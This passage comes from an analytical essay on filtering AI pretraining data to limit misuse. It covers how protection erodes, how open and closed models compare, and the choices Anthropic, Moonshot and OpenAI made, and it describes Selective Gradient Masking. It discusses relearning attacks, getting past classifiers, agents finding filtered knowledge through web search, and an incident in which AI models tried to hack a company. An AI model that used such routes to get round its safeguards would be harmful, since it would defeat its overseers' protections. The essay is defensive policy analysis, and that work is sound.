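METR's newer tests suggest that the trend doesn't extend to every kind of work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't find any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. This method is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when checking for it takes a long time. Epoch AI also cautions that tasks with harder-to-verify answers may not have sped up as much as its headline numbers imply.

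Laboratory work is often slow to verify. A developer can have a model attempt programming problems thousands of times overnight and reward it whenever the tests pass, but firing thousands of pots would take much longer. So models' success rates at deriving knowledge will probably rise more slowly when that knowledge needs physical testing, though nobody seems to have measured this.

How long a filter protects therefore depends on its subject. Hacking skills are close to what METR tests, and an attacker can often check an attempt by running it, so falling prices and rising success rates both quickly weaken a filter on them. A filter on a laboratory procedure should last longer, but part of the difficulty there is working out a plan on paper. Many of the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial went wrong at that stage, and models have since stopped making several of the mistakes that misled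 them.

### Weights that nobody can strengthen later

A company that serves a model can replace it as the protection weakens, much as the operator of a password system can raise the work factor of its hashing. But a developer can't change weights it has already published. Someone who downloads a filtered model in 2026 can still run it in 2030, on cheaper hardware, with better tools, and after further training by methods discovered after its release.

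The filter therefore has to be strong enough at release to last the whole period it is meant to cover. Suppose a developer wants an inference-only derivation to cost at least $10,000 for five years. The derivation has to cost $1 billion at release if prices fall tenfold a year, or about $23 million if they fall 4.7-fold a year.

Cheaper inference on an old model weakens the protection less when the knowledge needs physical testing, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. Newer models that are right more often are a greater danger. The original developer can filter the training data of its own later models, but other developers may not filter theirs.

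### When an unfiltered open-weight model catches up

The protection also ends when somebody publishes a comparable model without the filter. How soon this happens depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI put the gap at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and at four to seven months in a later analysis. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, is a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability, where Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. All of these gaps are longer than the three-month average that commentators have given for open-weight models in general.

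This is short compared with the time the formula gives. At *k* = 13, prices fall only about 3.6-fold in six months. So if a company already has a closed, unfiltered model with the knowledge, and an unfiltered open-weight model matches it six months later, the open-weight model will end the protection of any filter with an *M* above 3.6 before cheaper tokens do. Raising *M* from 30 to 1,000 would then add no time. The wait could also be zero, since a suitable unfiltered model may already be available, as DeepSeek's was when Moonshot cut the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

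A gap of several months can still mean a large difference in cost. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten. At those rates, Kimi K3 would need ten attempts on average to succeed once, and the closed models fewer than two. On a test of writing working attacks on browser software, the leading US models reached the most severe level in 20 of 41 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none, so the cost of reaching that level with Kimi K3 is unknown.

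US officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so those outputs would contain little of it, and The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 could have become good at most things this way without picking up the same hacking ability. If so, developers who copy a filtered model might also inherit its gaps, which would lengthen the wait for an unfiltered equivalent. But this is only a guess about one model, and Moonshot's next version had far more hacking ability.

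### What defenders gain

Cheaper inference also helps defenders against misuse. When OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company fended them off with some effort and with help from open-weight models, according to The Decoder. Better hacking tools don't seem to have harmed the public so far. Epoch AI polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But the polling covers only a few months, and a poll of individuals would miss many attacks on companies.

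Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because the leading models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. Falling prices are a good reason for ordinary customers, including defenders, to use the leading models. They are much less reassuring about misuse, since someone who wants to avoid monitoring will put up with a worse or more expensive model.

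When the knowledge gets cheaper to derive, how much defenders must improve to compensate depends on who can newly afford it. In the earlier example, each of the ten attackers with $1 million had a 9% chance of succeeding once they had the knowledge, and each of the 90 with $30,000 had a 0.1% chance. If the derivation cost falls from $110,000 to $11,000, those 90 can afford it too, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Defenders could offset that by cutting every attacker's chance of success by about 9% of its current value. But if all the attackers had the same 0.1% chance, expected successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, and defenders would have to cut that chance by 90%.

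A cut that large is most plausible for software. Defenders can search their own code for flaws with the same cheap models that attackers use, check each finding by running the code, and fix a flaw once for everybody who installs the update. They have an advantage if they get the best models several months before attackers get something comparable and users install the fixes in that time.

In biology, defenders have to run trials, manufacture drugs and stockpile equipment, and cheaper inference doesn't make any of that much faster. Better models may help defenders design a vaccine and attackers find a right answer sooner, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders need enough doses for a whole population. In biology, the gains from AI will probably make up for the filter's declining protection only if defenders start work while the filter is still effective.

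## What filtering costs legitimate users, and what developers have chosen

A developer who expects the protection to weaken can make it stronger at the start by filtering more widely. A model that lacks both the hazardous material and the neighbouring science has less to reason from, so each attempt to derive hazardous knowledge is less likely to succeed. But doctors, students and researchers also rely on the neighbouring science, and the model is worse at helping them without it.

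### What a wider filter takes from everyone else

The dose of an old heart drug for a patient with weak kidneys can serve as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Suppose a filter has removed every table that gives the dose, so a model has to work it out from four things: how the drug leaves the body, how a blood test reflects kidney function, how the drug's level in the blood depends on the dose, and what level the heart tolerates. In this example, the model gets a step right 90% of the time if its training text covered the subject, but only 30% of the time if a wider filter removed that subject too and the model has to improvise.

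| Subjects removed besides the dosing tables | Chance that all four steps are right | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 1.5 |
| One | 22% | 4.6 |
| Two | 7.3% | 14 |
| Three | 2.4% | 41 |
| Four | 0.8% | 123 |

Removing each extra subject triples the number of attempts needed but only adds to the losses for other users. If checking is free and inference prices fall 13-fold a year, the price drop offsets each tripling in about five months. Even if all four subjects are removed, it offsets the added cost in a little over a year and a half. But the model lacks knowledge of kidneys and drug metabolism for as long as anyone uses it, so a hospital pharmacist would have little reason to use it.

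How much legitimate users lose depends on how easily they can get the filtered knowledge elsewhere. A pharmacist with a dosing handbook loses half a minute, so filtering out a single published fact does little harm, but it also gives little protection. The loss is much larger when a model has to use the knowledge thousands of times without a person involved. An AI agent that screens possible new drugs can look up a fact it knows it needs, but it won't look up a connection it has never heard of. This loss will probably grow as researchers hand more of their work to agents.

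Filters also remove harmless text by mistake. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that one biology filter from the *Deep Ignorance* work caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted, and the rest were ordinary science.

The same work directly compares a narrow filter with a wide one. The researchers trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The narrow filter dropped only the biology articles, while the wide one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens for the narrowly filtered model and 92 million for the widely filtered one. Removing the extra fields increased resistance to relearning by about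 8%, a small gain for the amount of material removed. The comparison is weak evidence about derivation, though, because models this small can't derive missing knowledge by reasoning. Filtering neighbouring fields should matter more to a model that has to reason from them than to one that is reading the missing articles.

### Why Anthropic decided against filtering for chemical and biological weapons

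Early in 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had looked into filtering for these weapons and judged it a poor fit. Wei began with the main attraction of filtering, which is that if a model doesn't have the knowledge, it matters much less whether someone tricks it into ignoring its rules or steals its weights.

Wei reported that removing only the information directly related to such weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei thought this would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. It wasn't clear to Anthropic that the reduction in risk was worth the loss to the life sciences.

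Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools for research and rely less on memorized knowledge. Anthropic had also tried filtering that kind of training data, but this did not provide enough assurance. The company prefers Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers, because it can update them when someone finds a new way around them.

Readers on LessWrong noticed that this sounded gloomier than the study by Chen and colleagues, which the same company had published only months earlier, and asked what had changed. Possibly nothing had, because the filter in that study reduced the model's correct answers on hazardous questions by only about 9%. Someone who needs assurance against a catastrophe could fairly call that a small effect.

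One reader objected that much of Wei's account was prediction, since Wei gave no figures and the claims about tool use and further research were both about the future. The objection seems right, but the prediction about tools has a good basis, because O'Brien and colleagues had already found that filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt.

Another participant built a stronger argument on Wei's point about tools. Even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge from the weights and damaged nothing else, an agent with web access could still find that knowledge and reason about it. The developer would have to train the agent not to do this or monitor it while it works, and a developer who can do either reliably doesn't need the filter.

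The argument depends on the word "reliably". If a classifier misses one request in 50, a person who gets past it has a complete answer from an unfiltered model. With a filtered model, the same person still has to get the agent to search, read and put the pieces together, and each of those steps passes through the classifier again. The filter is also the only one of these measures that still works after someone steals the weights. A filter on a served model is therefore a second line of defence, and the developer has to decide whether it is worth a worse model for biologists. Anthropic decided it wasn't, at least for this subject. Wei left open that it might be for others, such as papers on how to keep AI systems under control, which few legitimate users would miss.

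A participant in the forum discussion also claimed that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related material out of the training data for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep it below the company's threshold for stricter protections. According to the participant, the model hadn't ended up conclusively below that threshold. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under the stricter protections in May 2025 as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The release doesn't show that the filter had no effect, since nobody outside the company can tell how much it changed the model without an unfiltered version for comparison.

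### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien, whose 2025 results had been much more encouraging, welcomed Wei's account but thought it had too little detail to settle anything. He wanted to know how carefully Anthropic had filtered the data, whether it had run the experiments at scale or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had tested the models with textbook-style questions or with realistic tasks designed by experts.

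He also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the removed text. Deleting a tenth of the biology in a corpus will make a model worse at harmless questions simply because it was trained on less biology. O'Brien's team had replaced the text it removed with more general biology, and he reported that this prevented most of the damage. His filtered models showed no notable loss on a college-level biology test. He conceded that simple filters will struggle to be precise and that multiple-choice tests have many limitations.

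These results contradict Wei less than they seem to. Wei was worried about specialists, and a model can keep the college biology that students need while losing material that only a specialist would miss.

O'Brien's answer was that a developer doesn't have to give everyone the same model if an ability is useful to a fairly small number of scientists but the danger comes from the general public. More than 99% of users could have a filtered model that is useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, and registered biologists could have another that keeps the hazardous knowledge. This approach suits cases where the danger comes from many unskilled people. It helps much less if most of the expected harm comes from a few well-resourced attackers, because they are the most likely to get hold of a scientist's account.

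Anthropic could settle part of the disagreement fairly cheaply. One participant estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000, so five pairs of models, each pair comparing a wider filter with a narrower one, would cost about $200,000. But those models would be too weak to show what happens when a strong reasoner lacks the knowledge, which is what Wei's prediction depends on. O'Brien said his collaborators wanted to study how the effects of filtering change as models grow but lacked the computing power.

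### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made the opposite choice for its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published a comparison with and without the cuts. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during later training, although nobody was training it to hack. It traced the rise to security material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the mid-training data, a selected mixture of text used to continue training after the main pretraining run. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks. The weights still contained what Kimi K3, the model it started from, had learned in pretraining.

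The test uses real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. According to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), the model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to break in and retrieve a hidden string in an isolated environment, with no strict limit on time or length of reasoning.

Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model managed it within three attempts, and the model scored 90.5% without the cuts and 81.0% with them. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, those scores would mean a 54% chance of success on each attempt without the cuts and 43% with them. The expected number of attempts needed to solve a task would then rise from about 1.84 to 2.35, or by 28%. Treating the scores as success rates for single attempts would give a rise of only about 12%. Even with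 the larger figure, at a few dollars an attempt, the added cost would be too small to matter to most users.

But the tasks are surely not equally hard, and very different effects could produce the same average. The four scores Moonshot published, including those for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's model, all match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If the test does have 21 tasks, the unfiltered version solved 19 and the released one 17. The cuts may have made every task slightly harder, or they may have left 17 tasks unchanged and made two too hard for the model to solve. In the second case, the effort needed for those two could have risen a thousandfold without changing the average. The difference of two tasks could also be luck, particularly if Moonshot ran the test only once. Telling these cases apart would require the number of successes on each task over many attempts, with both versions of the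 model.

The effect also depends on how the tasks relate to each other. Someone who needs only one way into a system can ignore the two lost tasks and use one of the other 17, but a long procedure fails if any step fails. If a procedure has ten independent steps and a model gets each right 90.5% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds 37% of the time. At 81.0% a step, it succeeds 12% of the time, which triples the expected number of attempts. A modest filter may therefore hinder laboratory procedures more than the exploitation of software flaws.

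Moonshot's release standard was relative: K3.1 Pro should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. Maier reports the company's statement that the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it passes with 81%. The level the standard allows rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger closed model, so it stops an open model from being the first to reach a new level of ability but sets no fixed limit on what an open model can do. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

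When Antipov wrote, nobody outside Moonshot could test how easily further training would restore the lost ability. Outsiders can now run that test because anyone can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. They would also need the version without the cuts to repeat Moonshot's comparison. The government tests by UK AISI and CAISI covered only the earlier Kimi K3.

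### OpenAI's filter for its open-weight model

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. According to company documentation quoted in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI removed harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters it had built for GPT-4o. Reusing those filters meant the choice took little extra work. OpenAI had therefore already filtered data for a closed model, a use for which Anthropic later judged the method a poor fit.

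The company didn't publish how much the filter removed or what an unfiltered gpt-oss could have done. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, told Goldman that the large companies have the resources for such research but reveal very little about their pretraining.

OpenAI tested the worst case in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Its researchers acted as a capable attacker would, fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of concern for biology.

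This is a better test for a release decision than a multiple-choice exam on the untouched model, because it covers two ways to get the missing knowledge without deriving it, fine-tuning and looking it up. But it can't show how much the filter contributed, since gpt-oss may have fallen short either because of the missing text or because it was a smaller model. A better open-weight model would overcome the second problem even if nobody restored the data. The result is also from August 2025, and fine-tuning methods have improved since then.

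### Giving the full knowledge to some users

In O'Brien's two-model proposal, the developer pretrains one model on filtered text and makes a copy. The developer then pretrains the copy further on the withheld data, gives it the usual later training, and offers it only to registered users.

A copy of the filtered model with the missing knowledge restored should be much cheaper to make than a second model trained from scratch. In the chess and programming experiments by Marosi and Antal, models that had progressed further on other text learned a withheld skill from less data. This helps a developer restore the knowledge, but it also helps an attacker who has the right text. The developer already has a well-sorted collection of everything it filtered out, and has to guard it about as carefully as the full model.

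Shilov and colleagues take a different approach, which makes one training run serve for both versions. They set aside a small part of the network for the hazardous subject, train so that the knowledge collects there, and delete that part at the end. A language model's layers contain attention heads, which gather information from earlier words, and hidden units, which process it. In one experiment the researchers reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Training then depends on how a classifier has labelled the text:

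1. On text labelled hazardous, the program adjusts only the reserved parameters.
2. On text labelled safe, it switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to do without them.
3. On text that the classifier couldn't label with confidence, it adjusts everything as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method is called Selective Gradient Masking because it blanks out part of the gradient, which is the list of adjustments the program is about to make.

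This method's main advantage over filtering is that it works better when the labels are wrong. When a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it like any other text. With this method, much of what the model learns from an unlabelled document still goes into the reserved parameters, apparently because they already handle that subject and respond most strongly to it. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and deliberately leaving some of the Spanish unlabelled. The model's knowledge of Spanish came back quickly under ordinary filtering once even a small share slipped through, but much more slowly with the reserved parameters. Leakage into the rest of the network also shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

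The method left the model worse at English than a filtered one, and on Wikipedia the model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. But at any given level of general ability, it knew less biology than a model trained with either the narrow or the wide filter. It resisted relearning about as well as the wide-filter model, needing 92 million tokens of biology to catch up. A model whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training, using a method called RMU, needed 13 million.

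This design is attractive for access control because it gives the developer both models at once. The developer can serve the complete network to vetted biologists and the reduced one to everybody else, or publish only the reduced one. But a reduced model reasons just as a filtered one does, so this design shouldn't make hazardous knowledge any harder to derive than good filtering would. It does remove that knowledge more precisely, which spares some harmless knowledge, but the evidence for this comes only from models thousands of times smaller than the ones people use.

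Vetting has drawbacks that none of these experiments measure. The company has to decide who counts as a biologist, and it is most likely to turn away students, independent researchers and doctors at institutions it has never heard of. An outsider with a stolen or rented account also gets all the withheld knowledge without having to derive it.

### When a developer gains from raising the cost

A filter is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds what legitimate users lose. Suppose 200,000 students and researchers each lose $50 worth of time a year to a filter, or $10 million in total. If the filter prevents a tenth of the expected harm, that harm must exceed $100 million a year for the filter to be worthwhile. If vetted access restores four fifths of what users lost, the threshold falls to $20 million.

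The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models, because their developers have few other lasting protections. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and filtering is one of the few ways to make a capable model fit that description. Filtering helps if the model would otherwise be the best openly available source of the knowledge. If an equally good unfiltered model can already be downloaded, the filter barely hinders attackers but still deprives honest users. The text needed for fine-tuning also has to be hard to collect, and the knowledge should require physical testing, so that cheaper inference doesn't soon let attackers derive what was filtered out. The developer also can't easily give vetted scientists an unfiltered version, since one leaked copy of the full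 weights would end the protection for everyone.

Filtering adds less protection to a served model than to one with released weights, because the developer can screen requests, close accounts and update its safeguards after release. It is most useful when the other safeguards would all fail together, as when someone steals the weights or finds a trick that defeats every classifier, and when it forces a user to make hundreds of attempts, which the company can notice, instead of asking one innocuous-looking question. The company also has to monitor what its agents read, or they will find the filtered information through web search. For subjects that few legitimate users need, these benefits may be enough to justify filtering. For biology and chemistry, the company would need a version for vetted users that is good enough to keep scientists from moving to a competitor's unfiltered model.
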